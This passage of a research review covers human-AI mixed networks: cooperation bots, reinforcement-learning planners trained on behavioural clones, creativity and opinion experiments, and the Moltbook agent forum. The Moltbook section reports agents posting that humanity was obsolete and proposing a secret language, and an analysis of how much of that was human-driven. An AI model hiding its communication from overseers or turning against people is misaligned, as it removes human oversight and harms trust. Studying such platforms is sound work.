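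*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) later found that random choices also help groups of only artificial agents with the same kind of problem. The effect has the same direction in mixed and agent-only groups, probably because the deadlock comes from the structure of the task and not from anything peculiar to people.

The colouring game also gives people no reason to exploit a bot, since everybody wins or loses together. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) shows that bots can help even when people can gain by free-riding. In the experiment, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, with bots added to intervene in their choice of partners. Cooperation usually declines over such a game, but with the bots it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.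 The bots worked even when people could identify them as bots. Disclosing that an agent is a bot therefore does a lot of harm when the agent relies on a person to return its cooperation, but may do little when the agent changes who meets whom.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) moves from games between models to games with people. One of its games is the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing the option it preferred, even against a scripted partner that alternated. It could predict the alternation when asked, but did not use the prediction when choosing.

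Akata and colleagues changed the prompt so that GPT-4 predicted the other player's next move before choosing its own. GPT-4 then began to alternate with the scripted partner. When they tried both versions with people, the version that predicted first coordinated more successfully. The direction of the improvement transferred, which is what a developer choosing between two prompts needs to know. The scripted partner was a useful test because it copied a habit that people have and that two copies of the unmodified GPT-4 would not have shown. Current reasoning models may make such predictions without being told to, so this prompt may not help newer agents.

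## Policies trained on simulated players and then used with people

Shirado and Christakis chose the amount of randomness in their bots by hand. A computer can also search for a good design through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly selects those that bring the most reward. The program needs far more practice than people could give it, so researchers train it with simulated players, and it may adapt to habits that people don't have. Several research teams have trained policies (rules for choosing what to do) in this way and then tested them with people. Their simulated players ranged from close copies of people to agents built without human data.

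### Sharing out a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which four players depend on a pool of 200 imaginary flowers. In each round, a planner divides flowers among the players, and each player chooses how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. The number of returned flowers then grows by 40%. The pool cannot hold more than 200 flowers or recover once empty.

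If the group returns 71% of what it receives, growth restores the pool to its previous size, so the players can keep 29% indefinitely. But each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything and relying on the others to return some.

The hand-written planners in the experiment all used one formula:

offer to a player = *w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · (the player's last return / all players' last returns)

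Here *R* is the number of flowers in the pool, and *w* sets how equal the offers are. Suppose each of the four players receives 50 flowers and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8. With *w* = 1, the planner next offers everyone 14.7 flowers, including the two who returned nothing. With *w* = 0, it offers 19.6 and 39.2 to the two who returned something and nothing to the others. Those others then have no flowers to return, so they are out for the rest of the game.

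### From recorded games to a trained planner

Koster and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, built their own planner in four steps:

1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under various planners.
2. They trained neural networks on these records to predict what fraction of an offer a player would return, given the current offers, everyone's previous returns and the size of the pool. A network trained like this, to choose as people do, is a behavioural clone.
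3. They put clones in all four seats and used reinforcement learning to train a planner that maximized the players' total earnings over 40 rounds.
4. They tried the finished planner on new groups of people.

The clones had learned from people playing this same game, unlike the prompted language models on the lattice. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version that describes the methods more fully, adds that roughly 40% of the recorded games used prototype AI planners. The clones had therefore learned from people's reactions to these planners as well as to simple rules.

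The main experiment involved 160 groups of four players, with 40 groups for each planner. In the table, inequality is the Gini coefficient of the players' earnings, which is 0 when everyone earns the same.

| Planner | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Lasted with all four players | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
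| Trained on clones | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

Groups with the trained planner earned about 150% more than groups under the proportional rule, the best hand-written rule. Earnings under the equal and mixed rules were evenly spread mainly because there was little to share. It is unclear from the article whether the 55% refers to all 40 games or only to the 26 that lasted, but only the first reading gives a whole number of games (22).

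The trained planner typically withheld flowers for one to five rounds from a player who gave too little back, and then made a generous offer that let the player rejoin. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. Koster and colleagues turned this into a simple rule by setting *w* = (*R*/200)²² in the formula. The rule shares flowers equally when the pool is full, but *w* falls to 0.32 at 190 flowers and 0.10 at 180, so sharing soon becomes almost proportional as the pool shrinks.

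### How much credit the clones deserve

Koster and colleagues attribute the planner's success to the accuracy of the clones. They compared games between clones with games between people on four outcomes: total earnings, inequality, the number of players still receiving flowers and how long the pool lasted. The two sets of games closely matched in both average and variation under every planner.

The simple rule was a harder test of the clones, because none of them had learned from games that used it. Simulations with the clones predicted that people would earn about as much under it as under the trained planner. In a second experiment with new players, earnings under the two did not differ significantly, and both beat the proportional rule, so the ranking of the options transferred from clones to people.

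The evidence that the clones' accuracy caused the planner's success is less direct. A clear test would train the same planner on worse clones, or on simulated players built without human data, and then try both versions with people. The third experiment came closest to this. Koster and colleagues trained new clones on 990 games and a second planner on those clones, and people earned more under this planner than under the simple rule. That fits the idea that better clones produce better planners. But the third experiment had 80 groups per planner instead of 40, so it could detect a smaller difference, and the two trained planners were never tested against each other.

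Koster and colleagues considered earnings as well as accuracy when choosing the clones that the first planner practised on. They picked four versions that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under a planner that made random offers. This is a sensible check of whether a game goes as it should, but a clone could pass it without predicting individual people well.

People preferred the simple rule to the trained planner, and rated it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's aim, so people may have preferred the rule partly because it was explained to them. Either way, players cared about more than the earnings that the planner was trained to maximize.

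### Taxes learned without human data

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a tax policy on agents that had learned nothing from people. Four agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins, and the more skilled agents earned more coins per house. In each of ten tax periods, a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the agents. The agents and the planner learned at the same time. Each agent learned to maximize its own income after tax and effort, while the planner learned to maximize equality multiplied by total income.

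The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. Among agents, the learned policy scored 16% higher than the Saez tax. Compared with no tax, the learned policy raised equality by 47% and reduced total income by 11%.

Zheng and colleagues then recruited people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had to change a good deal to make the game playable:

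- They removed trading, because people found none of the trading screens usable enough.
- Only building a house cost effort, and it cost 15 units, up from 10.
- A game lasted five minutes, and the screen showed how many more houses would be profitable to build.
- People earned less than agents, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.
- The planner no longer changed its rates from one period to the next. Everyone played under a single schedule, nicknamed "Camelback", with higher rates on middling incomes than the other systems had.

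Groups of four played under each of four tax systems in random order. A first batch of 58 people played 57 games, and a second batch of 57 people played 68 games.

| Learned policy compared with the Saez tax | Among agents | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × total income | 16% higher with changing rates; about level with the fixed schedule | About level (first batch) |
| Welfare, giving more weight to poorer players | About level with the fixed schedule | Significantly higher (second batch) |

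The 16% advantage among agents came from the policy with changing rates, which people never played under, so the two headline results don't show that the advantage disappeared once people took part. The fixed schedule only matched the Saez tax among agents, and did so again among people. On that measure the result transferred, although it was modest.

Among agents, part of the learned policy's advantage came from trade. Under the Saez tax, the most skilled agent gathered more of its own materials and bought less from the others, which lowered their incomes. The human games had no trade, so they could not have tested this mechanism.

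Unlike the agents, people also blocked each other's access to wood and stone and sometimes trapped other players in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trading was partly responsible, since agents that could trade had less to gain from keeping others away. They excluded 14 games in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, to remove players who had bad connections or had not really taken part. That rule could also have removed games that went badly because of blocking or the tax itself.

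The later versions omit the human study. When Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) rewrote *The AI Economist*, they left it out of the abstract and the list of contributions. In the *Science Advances* version, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report no experiment with people in their results or discussion. They report a 12% advantage over the Saez tax in the comparable four-agent economy, and say that their simulations lack grounding in real-world data. Evidence that the learned schedule works with people therefore comes only from the 2020 paper.

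### Agents that trained with copies of themselves

Self-play trains an agent against or alongside copies of itself. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why that success may not carry over to teamwork. An opponent's mistake can only help a program that has prepared for perfect play, but a partner's mistake hurts it. In their small example, an AI that expects its partner to choose the best option aims for 8 points and gets 1 when the partner chooses something else.

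Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it, and both earn the same points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one clone on half of these games as a practice partner for an agent, and another on the other half to act as a simulated person in tests.

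Self-play agents scored very well with each other but far worse with the simulated person. Agents that had trained with the first clone did much better with it. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent, and the clone-trained agents scored significantly higher than the self-play agents. They also scored higher than agents that had trained in a group with other agents. The clone-trained agents outscored the best rival in three kitchens and roughly matched it in the other two, where the clones imitated people poorly.

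Some of the failures had obvious causes. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

The clone-trained agents' lead was smaller with people than with the simulated person. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. One self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when somebody was standing in the way, and people learned to stay out of its way. A clone never learns this, so a test with clones underestimates how well self-play agents do with people.

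Carroll and colleagues also raised a different explanation for their main result. The clones behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with them may have prepared agents for a wider range of situations, whether or not the clones resembled people. The researchers thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the agents trained in a group had also failed, but later research gave it a good deal of support.

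### Varied partners in place of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point, and saved each agent before training, halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions, which included beginners and experts with different habits.

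In tests with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup than self-play agents and agents trained with a clone, and people preferred it as a partner. Including unfinished versions of agents in training was essential. The table shows deliveries per game with and without them, in tests with other agents.

| Partner in the test | Unfinished versions included | Finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
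| Clone of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Leaving out the unfinished versions also significantly reduced deliveries when people played. In this case, tests among agents correctly predicted which training method would suit people. The tests included agents that differed from the one under test, and one of these was trained to imitate people. Human data therefore helped to choose the design, even though it was not used to train the agent.

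This was a win over a rather weak form of human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier experiment, and trained each clone on half of their games. A single clone also averages over many people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that clones did not cover the full range of ways the original players divided the work between two cooks.

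Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, found a better use for the records. They trained a model on human or simulated games to represent each partner's style as a set of numbers. Changing the numbers generates new partners, including blends of styles that nobody had recorded. Contrary to earlier published results, human data was highly effective in tests with real players, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. The added variety from generated partners improved the results with both kinds of data.

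Agents trained without human data have also kept improving. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), CoMeDi, an agent trained on deliberately different ways of playing, was the only agent with which people scored higher than with an expert human partner.

The newest test varies the kitchens as well as the partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play with six agents in two kitchens. Their own agent scored highest and people rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its five rivals, including CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play, had trained in both. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training across many kitchens might let self-play catch up. But in a simpler foraging game, Zhang and colleagues found that varied surroundings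 alone were not enough. With a new partner in a new place, an agent trained only in varied surroundings scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with Liang and colleagues', so their result doesn't show that human data has become unnecessary. Their games were also short, at 200 steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, about four minutes, partly to see how well teams adapt during a game, and notes that many earlier tests used only 400 or 600. All these tests with people paired one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes an experiment that also included teams of two people and one AI, which is closer to a mixed network.

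Training with varied partners does not guarantee flexibility either. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with unfamiliar artificial partners that each did only part of the work. When the partner only loaded the pot, a self-play agent fetched a plate about 22 times per game but never started the cooking, so it served nothing. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with varied partners, also failed to start the pot with this partner. A person who sticks to one job could presumably cause the same failure.

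### When human data is needed

Fictitious Co-Play outperformed the clone-trained agents without using human data, so human data cannot be the whole explanation. The result suggests that simulated players mainly need to cover the range of things that real partners do. In a kitchen where both cooks want the same thing, partners differ mostly in skill and habit, and partially trained agents with different starting points can supply much of that variation.

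The common pool game is harder to simulate without people. Its players gain by keeping flowers, and the result depends on how they react to a free-rider or to a planner that has just cut them off. There is no particular reason to expect agents trained only to maximize earnings to react as people do. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which may produce poor partners if a task's reward does not match how people approach the task. Human data therefore probably matters more in the pool game than in the kitchen, but Koster and colleagues did not compare their planner with one trained without human data.

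The tax experiment can't settle whether human data made the difference. Its policy used almost no human data (the researchers only adjusted the brackets to what people earned), and its results with people were less impressive than the pool planner's. But Koster and colleagues kept the same game when they moved from simulated players to people, while Zheng and colleagues removed trading, changed the costs and fixed the tax rates. Those changes could explain the weaker results just as well as the lack of human data.

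Human data can also harm a policy that relies on it too closely. Carroll and colleagues built a planning program that chose nearly ideal moves by assuming its partner would act exactly like the first clone. When paired with the second clone, built from the other half of the same records, the program got stuck in loops. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the first clone handled the same mismatch much better.

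Even an accurate clone only repeats how people behaved when the researchers recorded them. People might later have learned, for instance, that keeping everything carries little risk, because the pool planner made generous offers to players it had shut out. Koster and colleagues checked whether behavior changed with experience in a fourth experiment, in which groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under their second planner and fell under the proportional rule, so people did not undermine the planner as they got to know it better. Simulations with the clones also predicted that, if nobody stopped them, games would last an average of 271 rounds under the first planner and 105 under the proportional rule, but no group of people played a game longer than about 40 rounds.

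## Stories and opinions passed through mixed networks

The most direct way to test transfer is to run the same task with people only, agents only and a mixture of the two. This measures both ends of the agent-share curve and a point between them. Researchers have done this with stories, word puzzles and opinions. In each case, participants receive something others have produced, work on it and pass on the result.

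### A story about a lost key

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) set up a five-by-five grid and started every position with the same short story, in which John panics because he can't find his front-door key, then hears his cat playing with it inside. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighbouring stories, picked one and elaborated on it. Nobody took part twice, and people did not know that an AI might have written what they read. All the agents were GPT-4o.

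The human-only network had 625 people and the mixed network had 254, for a total of 879. Shiiku and colleagues describe the mixed network as half AI, but the number of calls to GPT-4o implies 371 agents, which would make it 59% AI.

Another 100 people each rated the creativity of 20 stories from 1 to 5, without knowing who wrote them. To measure diversity, the researchers compared the words in pairs of stories from the same block of five rounds, giving more weight to unusual words. Stories with less in common scored as more diverse.

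| Network | Creativity, average | Change, first to last round | Diversity, average | Change, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.82 | not given |
| Agents only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.86 | +0.10 |

The all-agent network's stories remained the most creative throughout. They were also the most diverse in the first five rounds, when the mixed and human networks were about level, but by the end the mixed network's stories were the most diverse. Assuming steady change, diversity rose from about 0.81 to 0.91 in the mixed network and fell from about 0.90 to 0.86 in the all-agent network.

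Shiiku and colleagues explain this by what people and agents kept from the stories. In the human-only network, John, the cat and the keys survived to the last round. Agents soon dropped them, but then drifted towards the same few themes, with words such as "celestial" and "dreams" recurring. They suggest that in the mixed network, people kept the stories continuous while agents added new material. The word counts fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it. One test would have been to tell agents to keep the main character.

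The increase in diversity contrasts with research on individual writers. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Those who worked without AI all had different ideas, while 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". But those people never saw each other's ideas. Youngblood and colleagues argue that such experiments measure what happens when many people draw on the same source, and that a population whose members build on each other's work can behave differently.

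### How far to trust the story result

The mixed network's creativity score is surprisingly low. If its people had written as creatively as those in the human-only network, its agents would have averaged about 2.2, far below the 3.57 that the same model scored in the agent-only network. Agents may write more plainly when they start from a person's plain story, but Shiiku and colleagues don't discuss the gap. The scores also rest on few ratings, 2,000 for 1,875 stories.

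The diversity score averages over pairs, like the consensus score in the tangram experiment. In the mixed network, nearly half of all pairs combine a person's story with an agent's, so differences in word choice between people and agents could have raised the score on their own. There also seems to have been only one network of each kind.

*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* reports a larger experiment with the same kind of task, involving 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. The all-agent networks again started out diverse and then became less so, and the mixed networks were the most diverse. People in the mixed networks also wrote more varied stories than people in human-only networks, which averaging over two separate camps cannot explain. *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, reports that people in mixed networks also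 became more creative. The low score of 2.33 did not recur in the larger experiment, which found high creativity in the mixed networks. The diversity result is firmer than the creativity result.

### Searching for a hidden word

Creativity ratings depend on taste, so *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* used a puzzle with a right answer. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close its meaning was to the target. Each game had ten rounds. A round gave one player ten guesses, and the next player started from the best guess so far. The researchers compared four conditions:

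- a different person in each round (210 people in total)
- one person playing all ten rounds alone (179 people)
- Gemini 2.5 Flash in every round
- a person or a Gemini agent, chosen at random for each round (114 people)

Performance was the best score in each round, averaged over the whole game. Mixed groups averaged 87.8 and all-agent groups 65.3, with both human conditions in between. The mixed groups outperformed the human groups mostly because they improved faster early on. The human groups improved sharply around rounds 7 and 8 and had caught up by the end. The all-agent groups made little progress after round 5.

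A language model classified each round by search strategy. In all-agent games, agents stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People tended to try something unrelated when the score was low and search nearby when it was high. This difference explains how people and agents can help each other, with a person finding a promising area and an agent searching it thoroughly.

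The researchers interpret the agents' improvement in mixed groups, mentioned earlier, as agents adapting to people, but the agents may have improved without changing their strategy. An agent that always searches near the last good guess will score higher if people give it better guesses. The benefit is the same for anyone running a mixed network, but an agent that has not learned to explore will get stuck again when the people leave.

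Youngblood and colleagues write that mixed groups can both outperform and "out-diversify" groups of only people or only agents, but those two advantages come from different experiments. In the word search, 58% of the words guessed in a mixed game were unique, compared with 37% for agents and 86% for people playing alone. Mixed groups' guesses were less varied than people's, which is not necessarily a fault, since guesses become more alike as players close in on the answer.

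### Agents that drift towards the model's own view

Opinions add another complication, because a language model may already be biased towards one side. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 subjects on which the truth is known, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Their starting opinions were spread evenly from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and gave an opinion.

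When the claim was false, the average opinion ended at −1.33, and the standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60. The agents were less ready to accept true claims than to reject false ones, and their average opinion of true claims was 0.52. Agents told to dismiss contrary information continued to disagree, with a standard deviation of 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. The disagreement therefore came from the prompt, as in the fake news simulation described earlier.

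Much of the agreement came from the model rather than the discussion. In one run, all ten agents began as firm believers in the climate conspiracy, so none was there to argue against it, yet they ended at −1.3. Agents that never talked to each other also moved towards the truth when the researchers asked them repeatedly.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in newer networks of Llama, Qwen and Gemma agents discussing contested topics. They fitted equations of this kind to the agents' opinions:

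next opinion = *a* · (weighted average of the agent's and its neighbours' opinions) + *c* · (the agent's starting opinion) + *d* · *b*

The weights *a*, *c* and *d* add up to 1, and *b* is the position that the model favours on the topic. Including the last term reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Without it, a unanimous group's opinion could never change. With it, if *d* is 0.1, *c* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, a group that unanimously starts at −1 closes a tenth of its remaining distance from 0.5 at each step and is close to 0 after ten steps. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation (2026)* also reports that groups built on some model families move outside the range of their members' initial opinions, which averaging alone cannot produce.

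So newer models still drift, but towards whichever position the model is biased towards, which may not be the accurate one. Agents also don't always reach agreement. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Opinions converged more easily when agents with different views were linked, and could stay apart when agents were linked mainly to others who agreed with them. The pattern also depended on which of two models the agents used.

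### Compared with people who changed their minds

People's opinions also converge when they talk, so convergence alone doesn't make a simulation wrong. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured this convergence in *DEBATE* by having 2,788 people discuss one of 107 controversial topics in groups of four. Each person talked to the other three one at a time and gave a private opinion on a six-point scale before and after. The researchers then replaced each person with an agent that had the same background and starting opinion.

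The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents using Llama 3.1 8B. Both people and agents moved towards their conversation partners, but the effect was more than three times as large among agents. After further training on conversations from other human groups, the agents' fall was 0.06, closer to the human figure. The same training reduced excessive convergence in two other small models, Qwen3.5 4B and Mistral 7B. This makes the models better stand-ins for people, but it is weak evidence of how agents behave as participants on real platforms, because those agents may not have had this training.

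### Opinions in a mixed network

Gaubert and colleagues adapted the story grid to put people and agents into one opinion network. They filled its 25 positions with statements on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, placing the 14 that supported the claim in one half and the 11 that opposed it in the other. Each participant chose the nearby statement that the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. Over eight rounds, 200 people took part in the human network, and 100 people and 100 Grok 4 Fast agents took part in the mixed one.

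A language model coded each statement as 1 (supporting), 0 (neutral) or −1 (opposing). Polarization was the variance of these codes, which started at about 0.99 and ended at 0.45 for people, 0.36 for agents and 0.20 for the mixed network. Opposing statements disappeared from the mixed network, and without any −1s the variance cannot exceed 0.25. Its low polarization therefore reflects the loss of one side of the argument and not only compromise between the two.

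Even the order of the three networks is uncertain. Gaubert and colleagues ran the all-agent network 21 times, and the confidence interval for its average polarization (0.22 to 0.49) implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. One all-agent run could easily have ended as low as the single mixed run or as high as the single human one. The order also depended on the prompt. When agents gave their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, average polarization was 0.57, higher than in the human network.

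The method is more valuable than these first results. It can show which arguments survive when people and agents rewrite each other's statements, but not whether anyone was persuaded, because participants reported what they thought the group would accept. Collecting private opinions before and after, as in *DEBATE*, would measure persuasion too.

### People or just variety

In the word search, the mixed groups scored higher than either kind of unmixed group, and in the story networks they ended up more diverse than both. No weighted average of the unmixed results could have predicted either outcome. But both experiments also mixed participants with different habits, so the benefit might come from that variety rather than from the presence of people.

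The word-search researchers tested the effect of model variety by mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1. The mix averaged 72.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone and 64.1 for GPT-5.1 alone. Variety between models therefore produced about a third of the improvement that came from adding people to Gemini. Making a single model's guesses more random did not help. The larger story experiment also found partial benefits from combining GPT and Claude. A developer can get some of the effect in an agent-only society by using several models, but would still underestimate the effect of adding people.

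People can also keep passing on an agent's discovery after the agent is gone. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which three trained agents joined the first generation of a chain of players. The agents introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only about one person in 600 found alone, and it persisted through four later, all-human generations. An agent-only experiment could have shown that the strategy worked, but not that people would adopt it and pass it on.

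In the grid and word-search experiments, nobody told people that agents were taking part. On a platform that labels its agents, people might pass on less of what agents write, just as the tangram players were reluctant to adopt wording they attributed to an AI. The label could also encourage people to experiment. Youngblood and colleagues cite musicians who believed they were improvising with an AI when a hidden person was playing. The musicians expected less of their partner musically, but they felt less judged and took more creative risks.

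## Moltbook and other platforms built for agents

Moltbook is an internet forum meant only for AI agents, but people can also get posts onto it, and readers can't reliably tell which posts those are. Its data may therefore come from a mixed network with an unknown share of agents, although some researchers have treated it as a record of the largest agent-only society so far.

### A forum that people could only read

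Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026, after building most of it with an AI assistant. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic-based communities, but people are supposed to read without joining in. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through its owner's computer and messaging apps. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. Moltbook provides a second file, SKILL.md, which explains how to take part and suggests topics.

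More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Posts included claims of consciousness, the founding of a religion called Crustafarianism, declarations that humanity was obsolete and proposals for a secret language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

Then the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the exposed database to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

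Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. DW reported at the time that critics thought people had written many of the posts. But Meta was interested in a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. The forum is still running, and in June it listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments written by 181,585 agents up to mid-June.

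### Telling agents from people by the clock

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at when each account posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, called the heartbeat, which Li puts at four hours or more for Moltbook. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while posts prompted by its owner should come at irregular times.

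The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Here are three invented accounts:

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Average | Standard deviation | Ratio | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.16 | Autonomous |
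| 1, 1, 1, 13, 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.16 | Human-influenced |
| Nineteen gaps of 4 and one of 44 | 6 | 8.7 | 1.45 | Human-influenced |

The data covered 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first two weeks, but Li could not classify the 82% with fewer than five posts. By this measure, 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The autonomous group contains 1,510 accounts, or 2.7% of all the agents.

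### Irregular agents and regular people

An agent can post irregularly without its owner intervening. Li describes an agent as waking up, reading the forum and then deciding whether to post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the ratio is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and is classed as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it has to post on more than three quarters of its visits.

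The third account in the table shows a bigger problem. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, which left a long gap in the record of every agent that posted both before and after. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours would score well above 1. Li removed gaps shorter than a second but describes no correction for the outage. The outage can't account for all the irregularity, though, because only 9.2% of active accounts counted as autonomous in the days just before it. In the four days after the restart, the figure was 47.9%.

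Regular timing does not prove autonomy either, since a person can write an advertisement and schedule it. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the first part of the data, often within seconds of one another, and concluded that one person ran them with scripts. This activity was automated, but it was not the independent behaviour of agents.

Lai and colleagues also used timing to find agents that ran on a schedule, but got a very different result. They started with 38,199 accounts that had at least ten posts or comments and few long silences, and classed 30,076 of them (79%) as running on a schedule. Their test measures how far a typical gap is from the account's median gap on a logarithmic scale, so one long outage hardly matters. The test is lenient, because even an account that posted at random moments, at a steady average rate, would pass. It would score about 0.77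 with natural logarithms, under the limit of 1.0. On Li's measure the same account would score about 1, on the border of "human-influenced". The two teams also started from different sets of accounts, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how much of Moltbook is autonomous.

### What the outage can prove

Li compared timing with two other signals. One was the content of the posts, such as advertising or signs that an agent was completing an assigned task. The other was the owner's X account, which might have no followers or an automatically generated name. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that the three signals capture different kinds of human influence, but the result is equally compatible with one or more of them not measuring human influence at all.

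That leaves the outage as the main evidence for the method. When Moltbook came back, every agent needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with the 36.9% Li gives for accounts overall. Li concludes that people returned first and that the timing measure had correctly identified them.

There are several reasons to doubt this:

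- The outage itself raises the irregularity score of any account that was active before it and came back.
- An owner had to restore access even for an agent that then ran on its own. Whoever returned first had an attentive owner, which says little about who wrote the posts. Li acknowledges this requirement in one passage, but elsewhere writes that the regular agents needed no manual work and resumed before people did.
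- The dates don't add up. Li gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart, not 44. Some comments date from February 2, inside the longer period, so the restart may have happened a day earlier than stated. In that case the "first six hours" were not the first.

A better test would use agents whose owners had recorded which posts they prompted. Li notes that no such record was available.

### Where the famous posts came from

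Li also looked for the first post on each of six topics that had made headlines. None of the topics began with an account that Li classed as autonomous. Four, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, showed signs of human origin. A fifth, in which agents wrote about "my human", came from the suggestions in SKILL.md. The origin of the sixth, secret languages, was unclear.

The last result is weaker than it seems. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first posters. Three had irregular timing and one fell in between. Only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

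The other sign that a topic came from humans was that it became less common after the restart, when owners had to set up their agents again. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. But "my human", which Li attributes to the platform and not to people, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than consciousness (2.5), Crustafarianism (2.9) or cryptocurrency (2.5). A topic can also fade because it is no longer new, or because different agents have arrived. Three quarters of the accounts that Li first classed as autonomous did not post in the later part of the data.

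Stewart traced individual screenshots, which gives better evidence that people were behind some of the famous posts. Because the database was open, people could easily have been behind more. It is unknown how many of the rest came from agents alone.

### Owners who never write a post

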